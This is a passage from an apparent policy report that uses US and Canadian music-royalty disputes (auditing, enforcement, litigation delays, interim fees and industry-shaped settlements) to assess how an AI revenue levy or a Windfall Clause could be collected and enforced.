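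The MLC has had no such trouble getting its cases heard. It sued Pandora, the internet radio service that Sirius XM owns, in February 2024, arguing that various features had made Pandora's free radio an interactive service, which owes a higher rate. According to Sirius XM's report for the first quarter of 2026, the two sides had finished their written arguments on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial, and the court had set a trial for June in case one was needed. The MLC lost its main argument about bundles in its suit against Spotify, but only after a judge had considered what the regulation meant.

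If Congress paid an AI levy into a fund or had a new body collect it, the law would need a sentence like the one in section 115. Congress should also avoid charging related products on different bases. If Casar's and Wyden's proposals both became law, for example, a cloud company that sold computing and model access in one contract would have a reason to assign more of the price to whichever had the lower rate.

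### What an auditor could see inside an AI company

An auditor of an AI company would start with its published accounts, if it has any. Anthropic filed for a public share sale in 2026, and public companies have to publish audited accounts. Those accounts should give a reliable total for revenue, but the disputes in music have mostly been about how to divide it. Sirius XM reported $1.48 billion of subscriber revenue from its main business for the first quarter of 2026. The report does not separate satellite from streaming, so a reader could not use it to check royalty payments.

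Financial auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors, but smaller errors can change how much a developer owes under a levy. Suppose a developer with $20 billion of sales reclassifies $100 million from model access, which is subject to the levy, to consulting, which is not. Its total revenue and profit stay the same, so investors would hardly care, but a 3 percent levy would collect $3 million less.

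Usage logs can help auditors detect underpayment. A developer that charges by the token has to record which customer used which model and how many tokens each request consumed. An auditor could add up these records and compare them with the invoices. The auditor could also test whether the logs were complete by buying tokens under an assumed name and checking that the purchase appeared. None of this requires access to the text of anyone's conversations, so the law could let the developer remove that text before the audit.

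The logs would be much less useful for some other kinds of use:

- A developer's own experiments may never pass through its billing system, so an auditor might need the records of the computers that ran them.
- When a cloud company sells the model, that company holds the customer's bill and may hold the usage records too.
- When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer has no logs at all.

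The prices that related companies charge each other are easy for an auditor to find but hard to judge. For example, a contract may show that a cloud company charges a related developer $2 an hour for each chip. To decide whether $2 is suspiciously low, the auditor needs to know what unrelated customers pay, which the cloud company keeps confidential. SoundExchange's auditors have a similar difficulty because they can't compel third parties to hand over relevant records, although the company under audit must make commercially reasonable efforts to obtain them.

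Confidentiality could also affect who should do the auditing. A developer's records would reveal its discounts to large customers and the cost of running each model, which its competitors would want to know. If news publishers ran a collective that audited developers, the publishers might learn how much a developer could afford to pay them for training data. The music regulations limit who can see a company's confidential figures, and a levy would need at least that protection. Federal tax law goes further by making it a crime for officials to disclose a company's return without authorization.

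An audit cannot settle what a rule means. An accountant can find that Sirius XM attributed a certain sum to streaming, but whether the rule allowed that is a legal question, and SoundExchange could not get a court to answer it. Mealey's *D.C. Circuit* (2026) reports, in a dispute over background music, that the Copyright Royalty Board's interpretations do not necessarily bind the courts.

### Making a developer pay

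H.R. 10044 would create an excise tax, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would presumably collect. The IRS has much stronger powers than a royalty collective. It can demand records from the taxpayer and from other companies, such as a cloud company that sells the developer's model. If a return is wrong, the IRS can calculate the tax itself. If the taxpayer still refuses to pay, the IRS can seize its money or property after giving notice, without first winning a lawsuit.

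Penalties matter because a developer can weigh the chance of getting away with underpayment. Suppose a developer underpays a levy by $10 million and a late fee of 1.5 percent a month runs for three years. If forced to pay, it owes $15.4 million. Ignoring what it could earn on the money in the meantime, the developer comes out ahead on average as long as the chance of having to pay is below about 65 percent. The IRS can add a civil fraud penalty of 75 percent of the underpayment, which would raise the bill to $22.9 million and lower the break-even chance to about 44 percent. A collective that cannot sue may find it hard to collect even the late fee.

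But the IRS has trouble with prices inside corporate groups too. Microsoft disclosed in 2023 that the IRS wanted another $28.9 billion for 2004 to 2013, mainly because of how the company had divided profits among its subsidiaries. Microsoft disputes the claim. The IRS would find it even harder to collect from a foreign developer with no American assets, although it could collect from American resellers of the developer's model if Congress made them liable.

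| Enforcer | Access to records | If the payer refuses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS | Can demand them from the payer and from other companies | Assesses the tax and can seize assets | Prices within a corporate group; foreign sellers |
| Collective with a right to sue, such as the MLC | Monthly reports and periodic audits | Sues in federal court | Has to persuade a judge before it can collect |
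| SoundExchange under the 2025 ruling | Monthly reports and periodic audits | Negotiates, or leaves copyright owners to sue | The payer can reject the audit |
| Distributor under a Windfall Clause | Whatever the contract allows | Sues for breach of contract | Uncertain remedies |

### Suing on the Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is a contract between a developer and the distributor of its money, so normally only the distributor could sue, and a worker who lost a job to AI could not. English law allows a contract to give outsiders the right to enforce it, but a developer probably wouldn't agree to give that right to everyone. The choice of distributor therefore matters a great deal, because an organisation whose directors the developer had chosen might never sue.

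The distributor would also need a right to inspect the developer's books, since no regulation would provide one. Such a right is fairly easy to write. Sirius XM's direct licences already let record labels and publishers audit its payments, and the company reports that these audits often lead to disputes.

*England & Wales & Windfalls*, part of a series on how the clause would fare in different legal systems, treats the lack of useful remedies as the clause's most serious problem under English law. It warns that ordinary damages would probably not compensate the distributor, and that judges often could not order the developer to perform the contract instead.

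A distributor's ability to recover money from a developer depends on how the developer breaches the contract. If the developer earns windfall profits, owes $20 billion under the contract and doesn't pay, the distributor can sue for the $20 billion as a debt, without having to prove any loss of its own. The distributor is in a much worse position if the developer moves the technology to another company before the profits arrive. The developer then never earns a windfall, so no payment falls due. The distributor has to claim damages instead, and must convince a judge how much the developer would have earned from a technology that had not yet earned anything.

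O'Keefe and colleagues expect the duty of good faith in American contract law to close some of these escape routes. English courts rarely read such a duty into a contract, and are wary of it even when the parties write it in. Some lower courts have interpreted express good-faith clauses broadly, requiring each side to act honestly and stay faithful to their agreed purpose. But the Court of Appeal had considered such a clause only once in the decade before the analysis, and it limited that clause to two specific parts of the contract.

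The English analysis therefore recommends stating the clause's purpose at the start of the contract, adding general and specific duties of good faith, and prohibiting particular evasions. For example, the developer might have to give a day's notice before exchanging intellectual property for another company's shares, so that the distributor could ask a judge to stop the transfer. A month's notice would protect the distributor much better, because a day leaves very little time to find lawyers and prepare evidence. Neither notice period would help if the developer sold an early version of the technology without realising what it was worth, since that might not breach any duty.

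English courts do not enforce a promise to make a gift unless the recipient gives something in return or the parties sign it as a deed, a more formal kind of document. Directors are unlikely to breach their duties by agreeing to the clause.

Competition law poses a harder problem. If many developers signed the clause and publicly urged others to follow, the British competition authority might see this as coordinating to restrict competition, because companies that give away profits have less to spend on research. The agreements would then be void, and the companies could face fines of up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover. According to the analysis, this is unlikely, but developers should still avoid loudly publicising their signatures or encouraging rivals to sign. Following this advice would lose them some of the goodwill that O'Keefe and colleagues give as a reason for signing.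 The analysis also suggests asking the authority for an informal opinion beforehand, which seems better.

The distributor would also have to pay for a lawsuit, possibly against one of the richest companies in history. If its only income were the windfall, it would have no money until the developer paid. A small annual payment from the date of signing would fund regular audits and a legal reserve, and it would cost a large developer almost nothing. Even an English developer could agree to a contract under American law, which has a stronger duty of good faith than English law.

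## How long disputes last and what is paid in the meantime

A collective with a clear right to sue may still wait years for an answer while the company it is suing keeps selling. The Copyright Royalty Board has an eleven-month deadline for rate cases, but the deadline doesn't cover later appeals or lawsuits over what the rates mean. Those appeals and lawsuits take up much of the time in the American disputes below.

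| Dispute | Years the money covers | Main dates | Where the time went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonorecords III (streaming royalties for songs) | 2018–2022 | Opened January 2016; first decision January 2018; partly set aside August 2020; final rule August 2023 | An appeal and a second round of argument |
| SoundExchange v. Music Choice | 2009–2018 | Suit April 2019; sent to the Board December 2021; Board ruling published January 2025; appeal dismissed August 2026 | Finding a body with the power to interpret one phrase |
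| SoundExchange v. Sirius XM (first suit) | 2007–2012 | Suit 2013; Board ruling published November 2017; settled 2018 | The same detour to the Board |
| BMI v. concert promoters | July 2018–2022 | Old licence ended 2013; petition September 2018; rate set March 2023; set aside February 2026 | Failed talks, a trial and an appeal |
| MLC v. Spotify | From March 2024 | Suit May 2024; dismissed January 2025; new complaint allowed September 2025 | A second argument, over the value of audiobooks |
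| Canadian background-music tariffs | 2012–2019 | Decision November 2025 | The Canadian board's backlog |

### Seven years for five years of rates

Phonorecords III took seven years and seven months to set rates for a five-year period. The Board opened the case in January 2016, and its judges announced their decision on 27 January 2018, less than four weeks into the period. They then spent nine months handling requests to clarify it. The Librarian of Congress has sixty days to publish a final determination but took three months to publish this one. The appeal lasted eighteen months, and the second round before the Board took three years.

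In the D.C. Circuit's *Johnson v. Copyright Royalty Board* (2020), Judge Millett gave three reasons for setting aside much of the royalty judges' decision. The first was that the services had no notice that the royalty judges might both uncap the label calculation for every kind of service and raise the percentages. Nobody had proposed that combination before or during the five-week hearing, so the services had no chance to give evidence about it. Google had suggested removing the cap, but only after the evidence had closed and only with much lower percentages. David Strickler, one of the three royalty judges, had objected to the late change in his January 2018 dissent.

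The second reason was that the majority had not adequately explained why it rejected the previous settlement as a benchmark. The third was that the judges had changed how music revenue from a bundle is calculated without identifying a legal power to make so large a change so late. The publishers had asked for a different method after the first decision. The judges said that neither side had offered adequate evidence, then adopted an approach in line with the publishers' request "by default".

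The second round went slowly even though both sides agreed to do without live witnesses. The judges asked for extra written arguments in December 2021 and February 2022, and ruled in July 2022. Turning the ruling into a regulation took another thirteen months. According to the Copyright Royalty Board, the last disagreement was over the percentages of label payments for nine types of service. The final rule, which restored the original bundle formula, appeared on 10 August 2023, seven months after the period it governed had ended. Asking the parties to comment on the uncapped formula before adopting it might have taken the judges a few more months but prevented years of delay.

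Amazon, Google and Pandora also argued that the new rates could not apply to 2018. When old rates have no fixed end date, new ones normally start on the first day of the second month after publication, which would have been 1 April 2019. The parties can agree on another date, and the court found that they had. The Board's 2016 notice had named 1 January 2018, and the services had repeatedly used that date in their filings. Their main evidence against such an agreement was a sentence in a reply brief of nearly six hundred pages. At the percentages the judges finally adopted, starting fifteen months earlier added about $13.5 million to the royalties of a service with $1 billion of music revenue a year, if the percentage of revenue determined what it owed.

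Webcasters had a similar experience with their rates for 2011 to 2015. The D.C. Circuit threw out the first decision in 2012 because the judges who made it had been unconstitutionally appointed. It ruled on an appeal against the replacement decision in 2015, the last year the rates covered (D.C. Circuit 2015).

### "For the sole purpose"

Music Choice sells background music to shops and restaurants, and music channels to cable subscribers. The royalty on the server copies used for the background service was 10 percent of "Gross Proceeds" for 2009 to 2013 and 12.5 percent for 2014 to 2018. That term covers "all fees and payments, including those made in kind" from the use of recordings "for the sole purpose of facilitating a transmission" to businesses.

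The company uses some of the same server copies for both services. It argues that a copy that also serves homes is not solely for business use, so the income from playing it in shops doesn't count toward the royalty. Suppose shops pay a company $10 million a year for 50 channels, 40 of which also go to homes. If the company divides its income equally among the channels, only $2 million counts, and at 12.5 percent it owes $250,000 instead of $1.25 million. A rival that served only shops would owe $1.25 million on the same sales.

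SoundExchange says that all income from business customers counts. The judges agreed in the Copyright Royalty Board's *Ruling on Regulatory Interpretation for Business Establishment Services* (2025), deciding that the phrase limits only payments in kind. Music Choice doesn't take any, so the phrase would not help it. Music Choice's best argument is that the drafters must have meant the words to exclude something. The Board's reading meets that argument because it still excludes some payments in kind, and it doesn't reward a company for running a second business. But few readers would arrive at it without studying how the sentence came about.

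The Librarian of Congress adopted the definition of "Gross Proceeds" in 2002, after the only contested case on these royalties. The two sides then settled in 2003, 2007, 2012 and 2018, keeping essentially the same definition each time, and the Board generally has to adopt such settlements. The proposed settlement for 2024 to 2028, in the Federal Register (2023), still used the term while the lawsuit over its meaning was pending. Changing the definition would have meant bargaining over it, and each side may have thought the existing words favoured its position.

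SoundExchange sued in April 2019 after an audit, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Global Music Rights and Music Choice settle 95-song copyright case* (2026). The district judge found the definition ambiguous and paused the case in December 2021 so that the parties could ask the Board to clarify it. The Register of Copyrights had advised in 2015 that the Board could clarify its own regulations. Sirius XM's first dispute with SoundExchange had also been sent to the Board, but it settled before an appeals court could review the Register's advice.

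The Board reopened its old files in March 2022 and worked only from written arguments, but it did not rule until December 2024. Music Choice appealed two months later. In August 2026 Millett held that Congress lets the Board amend a past decision only to correct "technical or clerical errors", and that a disputed definition with tens of millions of dollars at stake was neither. The Board had heard only from Music Choice and SoundExchange, although the same words applied to every company in the business. She saw no sense in binding one company to a reading that didn't apply to its competitors, or binding competitors that had no chance to take part.

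The ruling was therefore not binding, and the appeals court could not review it. The case went back to the district court, which must decide what the phrase means and how much weight to give the Board's opinion. The district judge could have done this in 2021. More than seven years after the suit began, neither side has a binding answer.

### Canada's backlog

Canada has had longer delays over ordinary rate-setting. Its Copyright Board is supposed to approve tariffs, the prices that users pay to collectives, before they take effect. In *Canada's copyright tariff setting process*, a 2015 study for the Canadian government, the law professor Jeremy de Beer counted 852 tariffs that the board had approved for 1999 to 2013. On average, approval came 3.5 years after a collective filed its proposal and 2.2 years after the start of the year the tariff covered. Another 209 proposals were still waiting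 after an average of 5.3 years.

These averages include many tariffs that nobody seriously contested. Only 28 percent of the proceedings had a hearing. In those, the hearing came just over three years after filing, and the decision took almost 1.3 years more. The lawyer Howard Knopf, on his blog Excess Copyright (2016), complained that the study obscured how slow contested cases were. He estimated that they took six years or more, not counting any court review. His objection has some force because the board often approves many tariffs in one decision, and each counts separately in an average.

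In the Canada Gazette's *Time Limits in Respect of Matters Before the Copyright Board Regulations* (2020), the government blamed the board's delays on slow deliberation after hearings, drawn-out discovery and repeated motions. Sometimes the parties had asked the board not to start. Because of the delays, it said, users kept money in reserve against a possible increase, and some might not launch a service without knowing the rate. Jason Kee similarly told a parliamentary committee that "no one can build a business without knowing what the rates" will be, according to openparliament.ca. The government also said that songwriters waited for their money and that collectives had trouble collecting and distributing payments for years long past.

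Parliament increased the board's funding by more than 30 percent, and amendments that took effect in April 2019 told it to work as informally and quickly as fairness allows. Case managers gained powers to make the parties move faster. Collectives had to file their proposed tariffs earlier, and the tariffs had to cover longer periods. Regulations in December 2020 gave the board twelve months to decide a case after a hearing, with extensions only in exceptional circumstances. If there is no hearing, it must decide before the tariff takes effect.

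The twelve months begin on the last day for submissions, which the board chooses. On Excess Copyright (2021), Knopf objected that the rules let the board keep a case open long after a hearing should have ended. The results partly support his complaint. The Copyright Board of Canada's *2024-25 Departmental Results Report* (2025) shows that every tariff decision in the last three years met the legal time limits. But according to the board's *Proposed Tariffs for the Years 2027 and Beyond* (2025), it decided in November 2025 what shops and restaurants should have paid for background music from 2012 to 2019. In the same month it ruled on ringtones for 2014 to 2021.

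The Copyright Board of Canada's backlog seems to be shrinking. The board resolved 43 proposed tariffs in 2024–25 and received 34 new ones. In its *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025), the chief executive promises that by August 2029 the board will approve most tariffs before they take effect.

### Interim fees, true-ups and interest

Users keep playing music during these disputes, so they need to know what to pay until the final rate is set. American users usually keep paying the old rate. Canada's board can issue an interim tariff, as it did in May 2024 for the retransmission of television programmes, covering 2019 to 2028. A later payment or refund of the difference between the interim and final rates is called a true-up.

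An interim charge is useful only if it binds the payer. Gowling WLG's *Copyright year in review 2020* describes a dispute between York University and Access Copyright, the collective that had licensed it to copy extracts from textbooks. Access Copyright was unsure the licence would be renewed in time, so it obtained an interim tariff. The Federal Court of Appeal held in 2020 that the Copyright Board's tariffs don't bind a user who has no licence, and the Supreme Court of Canada agreed the next year. A developer that had made only a voluntary promise to pay might try to withdraw in a similar way, but it could not withdraw from a tax.

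Fast growth greatly increases the sum at stake. The table shows a company whose revenue triples every year while it pays an interim levy of 1 percent. At the end of the fourth year, a tribunal sets the rate at 3 percent, backdated to the beginning.

| Year | Revenue | Paid at 1 percent | Owed at 3 percent | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $1 million | $3 million | $2 million |
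| 2 | $300 million | $3 million | $9 million | $6 million |
| 3 | $900 million | $9 million | $27 million | $18 million |
| 4 | $2,700 million | $27 million | $81 million | $54 million |
| **Total** | **$4,000 million** | **$40 million** | **$120 million** | **$80 million** |

Interest adds little because two-thirds of the shortfall comes from the last year. At 5 percent a year, charged on each year's shortfall from the end of that year, the company would owe another $1.8 million. Even the 1.5 percent a month that SoundExchange charges for late payment would add only $6.5 million. A company growing this fast may earn more than that by investing the money. At a return of 30 percent a year, it would make about $12 million, so it would gain from waiting even after paying the late fee.

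Without a true-up, the company would keep the $80 million. Its revenue in the fifth year would be $8.1 billion, and each month of further delay would save it $13.5 million, which could cover large legal fees. A flat interim fee would make the shortfall larger. If the company had kept paying the first year's $1 million each year, it would have paid $4 million of the $120 million it owed.

The true-up equals 3 percent of the company's fourth-year revenue, which it could afford if it kept growing. If its revenue then fell to $300 million, the bill would exceed a quarter of its annual sales, and the fund might never collect all of it. The company also couldn't charge customers from earlier years for a cost it had left out of its prices. Workers who lost their jobs in the first year would have had help from a fund with only a third of the money it was due.

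If the interim rate turns out to be too high, the fund owes the company a refund. If the company had paid 3 percent and the final rate were 1 percent, the fund would owe $80 million, which it might already have spent on training courses.

| Arrangement | If the final rate is higher than the interim rate | If it is lower |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate continues, no true-up | The payer keeps the difference | The recipients keep the difference |
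| True-up without interest | The payer has had a free loan | The recipients have had a free loan |
| True-up with interest | The payer gains if its money earned more than the interest | The recipients gain if theirs did |
| Disputed part held in escrow | Neither side has had the use of that part | Neither side has had the use of that part |
| Payer pays the full claim first | The payer gains nothing by delay, unless the final rate exceeds the claim | The payer has made a loan and receives a refund |

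### Remedies and their record

Deadlines have worked best in easy cases. In July and August 2024 the Canadian board approved two tariffs that needed no hearing, months before they took effect in January 2025. An AI levy could use the same fast track for routine updates that nobody opposes, such as changes to the market value of a million tokens.

A deadline for deciding contested cases needs a consequence if the tribunal misses it. Some of the people the Canadian government consulted in 2017 wanted a limit of 24 months from the start of a case. Others feared that rigid limits would make hearings less fair and lead courts to send more decisions back. Phonorecords III gives that fear some support, because the failure to hear the services on one formula led to three more years of argument. Congress could make the interim rate final if the tribunal misses its deadline. That would give everyone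 certainty, but the side that preferred the interim rate would have a strong reason to stall.

In final-offer arbitration, each side names a figure and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. American baseball has long settled players' salaries this way, and a panel usually decides within a day of the hearing. In Phonorecords III, the method would have prevented the judges from adopting a formula that nobody had argued for. But it sacrifices some accuracy. In the satellite radio case for 2018, the two sides offered 8.1 and 23 percent and the judges set 15.5 percent, so either offer would have been more than seven points off the judges' rate.

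The parties would probably have made more moderate offers under that rule, because an extreme offer is likely to lose. An arbitrator who thought Spotify's audiobooks were worth $4 a month would choose the MLC's $1 over Spotify's $9.99, but would have chosen Spotify's offer if it had been $6. The method therefore suits a single disputed number, such as the AI share of a bundle. It suits definitions poorly, because the arbitrator would have to accept all of the winning side's wording. There is also little evidence of how it works with technology companies. Australia's 2021 law on payments for news provides for final-offer arbitration, but by the end of 2024 the government had not applied the law to any platform, so no case had reached an arbitrator.

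Keeping the old rate during a dispute costs almost nothing to administer and lets payments continue. It is reasonably fair to both sides with a true-up, but without one it favors whichever side prefers the old rate. A new levy, though, would have no old rate to keep, and Re:Sound's *Copyright Board*, a Canadian collective's account of the process, says that a first tariff for a new use can take especially long. Congress would therefore have to write the starting rate into the law. The old definitions would also become outdated. For example, a levy on chatbot subscriptions might not cover a developer that stopped charging for its assistant and instead earned commissions on what the assistant bought.

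The Music Choice case shows the need for binding rulings. Congress could give one agency the power to decide within, for example, ninety days whether a new product counts as AI revenue and how much of its price to count. The agency would publish the question so that competitors could comment. Otherwise, Millett's objection about companies that had no chance to take part would apply. Anyone the ruling affected could appeal, and it would govern future sales until the agency or a court changed it.

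Fast rulings would sometimes be wrong. Suppose a developer sells $100 million of bundles a month and the agency rules that 40 percent of the price is subject to a 3 percent levy. If a court decides two years later that the right share was 30 percent, the developer will have overpaid by $7.2 million. A refund with interest could make up for most of that. A ruling that set the share too low would do more lasting damage, because a tax office could not fairly collect more from a company that had followed it.

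Escrow removes the payer's reason to delay and protects the recipients if the payer fails. In the example above, the company would pay 1 percent to the fund and deposit the disputed 2 percent, which would come to $80 million after four years. Cable royalties already work somewhat like this while claimants argue over how to divide them. Under *17 USC 801*, the royalty judges can release part of the fund early and correct any overpayment in their final decision. This is safe because the total has already been collected and only the shares are in dispute. When the amount owed is in dispute, escrow ties up the developer's cash without helping workers in the meantime.

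Taxpayers often have to pay a tax bill before they can dispute it. A company disputing an American income-tax bill can usually go to the Tax Court without paying first, but for most excise taxes it has to pay at least part of the bill and then claim a refund. Casar's levy would be an excise tax, so it would presumably follow the same rule unless Congress chose otherwise. Paying first removes the advantage of delay, but only once the tax office has sent a bill, which can take years, as it did with Microsoft.

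For AI companies, paying first would work best with quick binding rulings. Microsoft changed how it packaged Copilot for consumers twice in 2025. If a ruling on those packages had taken as long as Music Choice's, three years from referral to publication, Microsoft might no longer have been selling either one when it arrived. With quick rulings, a developer would pay each month under its own reading of the levy, disclose any doubtful item and get an answer within a few months. If it disagreed, it would pay the disputed amount and appeal.

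This arrangement would be hardest on small developers, since a mistaken bill for $5 million could close a company that would have won its appeal two years later. Congress could let a company with little cash post a bond or pay in instalments during the appeal. The fund would need to hold back some of the disputed money for refunds, leaving it less to spend in its first years.

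## How large payers and rights holders shape the rates

The companies that can best afford to dispute royalty rates also do much to shape them. Most of this is ordinary bargaining, in which a buyer and a seller each push for a better price. Economists call it capture when a public body comes to serve the industry it regulates at everyone else's expense. In the royalty cases, whether a rate reflects bargaining or capture depends mostly on whether the people it binds had anyone bargaining for them, and whether the two sides really had opposing interests.

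### The broadcasters' own collective

In 1939 ASCAP controlled nearly all popular American music, and radio stations expected it to demand much higher fees when their contracts ended in December 1940. They responded by founding and funding a competitor, BMI, which signed songwriters and publishers whom ASCAP had neglected, including many in country music and blues. From 1 January 1941 the main networks stopped playing ASCAP's songs and relied on BMI's catalogue and out-of-copyright music. After ten months, ASCAP settled for much less than it had asked for.

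Founding BMI was hard bargaining rather than capture, because the broadcasters spent their own money and songwriters outside ASCAP gained a collective that would represent them. The arrangement looked stranger later, because broadcasters owned BMI until 2024. For more than eighty years, it negotiated radio fees on behalf of songwriters while belonging to the industry that paid them. AI developers could end up in a similar position if they founded the organisation that receives their payments.

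### Pandora and its benchmarks

Because the rate court relies on comparable deals, both sides have a reason to make deals they can later use as evidence. From 2011 several large publishers tried to withdraw their digital rights from ASCAP while leaving their other rights in place. Pandora, then the largest internet radio service, had to negotiate with them directly. EMI's publishing arm accepted its share of the 1.85 percent of revenue that Pandora was already paying ASCAP. Sony's publishing arm then got its share of an industry-wide rate of 5 percent, and Universal's got its share of a 7.5 percent rate. Since ASCAP has a little under half the market, those two deals implied rates of roughly 2.3 and 3.4 percent for ASCAP.

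Pandora sought a lower rate, like the 1.7 percent that radio stations paid ASCAP, which also covered their online streams. In June 2013 Pandora announced that it was buying a small FM station in Rapid City, South Dakota, and argued that owning the station entitled it to the broadcasters' terms.

In March 2014, Judge Denise Cote kept Pandora's ASCAP rate at 1.85 percent for 2011 through 2015, rejecting ASCAP's request for a rate that would climb to 3 percent. She gave little weight to Pandora's deals with Sony and Universal, partly because Sony had not given Pandora a usable list of its songs. Without the list, Pandora could not take the songs down and risked enormous infringement claims if the talks failed. She also found troubling signs that the two publishers had coordinated. She had earlier ruled that ASCAP's consent decree did not allow publishers to withdraw only their digital rights.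 The Second Circuit upheld both decisions in 2015.

In the BMI case that May, Judge Louis Stanton instead set the rate at 2.5 percent, as BMI had asked. He relied on newer deals that Pandora had made with Sony and Universal after they left BMI. Neither judge gave Pandora the broadcasters' rate.

Publishers and Pandora both tried to create facts that a judge might treat as market evidence. A judge who takes every recent contract at face value lets the largest sellers raise the benchmark by leaving the collective and returning with a higher rate, while one who distrusts all such deals has little evidence besides the old rate. Judge Cote's approach handles this better because she asked whether Pandora could realistically have refused the price.

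Publishers also asked the Justice Department to amend the decrees so that they could withdraw only their digital rights. The department refused after a review of about two years, according to Techdirt's *DOJ Makes Smart Decision On Music Licensing* (2016), which sided with the music users.

### Settlements that bind outsiders

At the Copyright Royalty Board, a settlement among industry groups can set the rate for everyone. The judges can refuse it only if its terms break the law, or if a participant objects and they find it unreasonable. The Board has described adopting a settlement as "principally a ministerial function" when no participant objects.

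Comments from anyone else carry much less weight. When SoundExchange settled with commercial radio stations over their streaming rates for 2026 to 2030, the Copyright Royalty Board received one comment, from a man who complained that he had not been allowed to join the case late. In 2013, according to the board's *Adjustment of Determination of Compulsory License Rates for Mechanical and Digital Phonorecords*, the parties to a settlement urged the judges to ignore comments from an outside lawyer, who had argued that a zero royalty for promotional streams was illegal.

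One objection can make a big difference to a royalty rate, as it did for CDs, vinyl records and downloads. The rate had been 9.1 cents a song since 2006. In 2021 the National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA) and the Nashville Songwriters Association International (NSAI) agreed with the three major record labels to keep it there until the end of 2027. The labels' parent companies also own some of the NMPA's largest members.

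A publisher usually splits this royalty equally with the songwriter. If the rate rose from 9.1 to 12 cents, a label would pay 2.9 cents more for each song, but its sister publisher would keep only 1.45 cents of that, so their parent company would be better off with the lower rate. The settling parties replied that no publisher would accept a low price that rival labels could also use. That reply is weaker when all three groups take part, since each is giving the others the same discount.

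The deal also came with a side agreement between the labels and the NMPA that waived some late fees. The side agreement took effect only after they filed the settlement, and the judges could not tell what each side had received in exchange.

George Johnson, a songwriter acting as his own lawyer, was the only participant who objected to the settlement. Songwriters and publishers who commented from outside the proceeding also unanimously opposed it, but the judges could not have rejected it on their comments alone. In March 2022 the Copyright Royalty Board refused to adopt the settlement, citing the sixteen-year freeze, the potential for self-dealing and the unclear side agreement. The judges had seen no proof of misconduct, but they wrote that corporate ties "do provide smoke".

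Six weeks later the same parties proposed a new rate of 12 cents, adjusted yearly for inflation. Johnson objected again, but this time the Copyright Royalty Board approved the deal, in December 2022. Although the companies still owned businesses on both sides, the rate was no longer frozen, and the side agreement was public and no longer depended on the settlement.

Johnson's objection therefore led to an increase of almost a third, though his own figures were hard to defend. In 2016 he had asked for at least 52 cents a song to make up for inflation since 1909. Sony Music Entertainment (2016) reasonably answered that recorded music prices had not risen nearly as fast as other prices.

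### The 2026 settlement and its critics

The rate-setting case for 2028 to 2032, Phonorecords V, has produced another settlement over physical copies and downloads. NMPA's *Motion to Adopt Settlement of Statutory Royalty Rates and Terms* (2026) asks the judges to keep the present formula, including the inflation adjustments. The NMPA, NSAI and the major labels signed it, along with the Music Artists Coalition and the American Association of Independent Music, a trade body for independent labels. The independent labels had opposed the 2022 deal without joining the case, and admitted that they should have joined.

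In 2022 the judges told the Songwriters Guild of America that its comments would have carried independent weight only if it had been a participant, so this time it became one. The settling parties told the judges that the Guild and three other participants "declined to join this settlement". The Guild and the publishing administrator Word Collections dispute this in their *Objection to Proposed Subpart B Settlement*, filed on 8 August 2026, saying that nobody showed them the settlement before the parties filed it. The songwriters' blog The Trichordist called the process "notification—not negotiation".

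The objectors want about 15.6 cents a song in 2028. The much stronger of their two inflation arguments is that the 12-cent rate adjusted 9.1 cents for inflation from 2006 only through the end of 2020. By the time the new rate began in January 2023, two more years of high inflation had raised the equivalent to about 13.6 cents. The arithmetic is sound, but the judges heard this complaint in 2022 and still found the settlement reasonable, though they noted that they might have chosen a different method.

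Their other argument is that the settlement would cut the rate back to 12 cents in 2028. This looks like a misreading. The formula multiplies 12 cents by the growth in consumer prices since November 2022:

rate = 12 cents × (latest price index ÷ 298.012)

The 2027 rate is based on a price index of 337.511, which Newsroom America reports as the most recent figure, and the formula gives 13.6 cents. If prices rise another 3 percent, the 2028 rate will be 14 cents. The rate could fall only if prices fell. However, the settlement's wording was confusing enough to lead to a 1 September order about clarifying it, which is listed on the Copyright Royalty Board's *Document search* page.

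The parties to the settlement promise to support it throughout the case and not to demand documents from one another. If the judges decline to apply it to some songwriters, the labels may propose any rate for those songwriters. An objector who wins could then face three major labels arguing for less than the settlement offered, and would have to pay lawyers and economists to answer them. The petition to take part costs only $150, but the Society of Composers & Lyricists' *The SCL Objects to the Phonorecords V Settlement* says the expense of taking part keeps the society out, although it has about 4,000 members.

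### Who counts as a participant

Large companies can also try to keep others out of the case. Global Music Rights, which licenses public performances of songs, petitioned to join Phonorecords V in January 2026. In April, Spotify, Amazon, Pandora and Apple filed *The Services’ Joint Motion to Deny the Petition to Participate* (2026), arguing that Global Music Rights lacked the "significant interest" the law requires because the case concerns mechanical royalties, which it does not license. They pointed out that the judges had once kept the NMPA out of a webcasting case for a similar reason. The NMPA took no position on the motion.

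The streaming services also worried that Global Music Rights, which bargains with many of them over performance fees, might see their confidential contracts and finances if it took part in the proceeding. Global Music Rights also had a real financial concern, since a service normally subtracts performance royalties before it pays the mechanical royalty. If the judges abolished that deduction, every extra dollar for Global Music Rights would cost the service a full dollar, and the service would bargain harder.

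Nine days later, Global Music Rights' *Notice of Withdrawal* (2026) informed the judges that "certain partners" had assured the company that the case would not hurt performance royalties. The notice does not name the partners or explain how they could promise that. These private assurances settled the question before the judges could consider it. That was efficient, but outsiders cannot tell what anyone promised.

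The streaming half of Phonorecords V remains open. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Here's exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want* (2026), the publishers and songwriters want services to pay the greatest of 20 percent of revenue, 40 percent of what they pay record labels, $2.40 per subscriber a month, or $0.004 per play. Spotify, Apple, Google and Pandora want to keep the 2027 terms, with a main rate of 15.35 percent. Amazon wants 13.4 percent.

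### Congress and private deals

A company that dislikes a tribunal's rate can ask Congress for help. Many webcasters warned that the charge per performance the Board set in 2007 would put them out of business. Congress responded with the Webcaster Settlement Acts of 2008 and 2009, which let SoundExchange agree on alternative terms with groups of webcasters, much as a 2002 law had done for small ones. Pandora and similar services accepted a deal to pay the greater of 25 percent of revenue and a reduced charge per performance. By 2015 the reduced charge was $0.0014, compared with the Board's $0.0023.

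Labels and performers both had seats on SoundExchange's board, so this was closer to bargaining than to capture. But the acts barred judges in later cases from considering the deals as evidence unless the parties agreed. This let the parties compromise without weakening their next case, but it also denied the judges some of the best evidence of what webcasters could afford.

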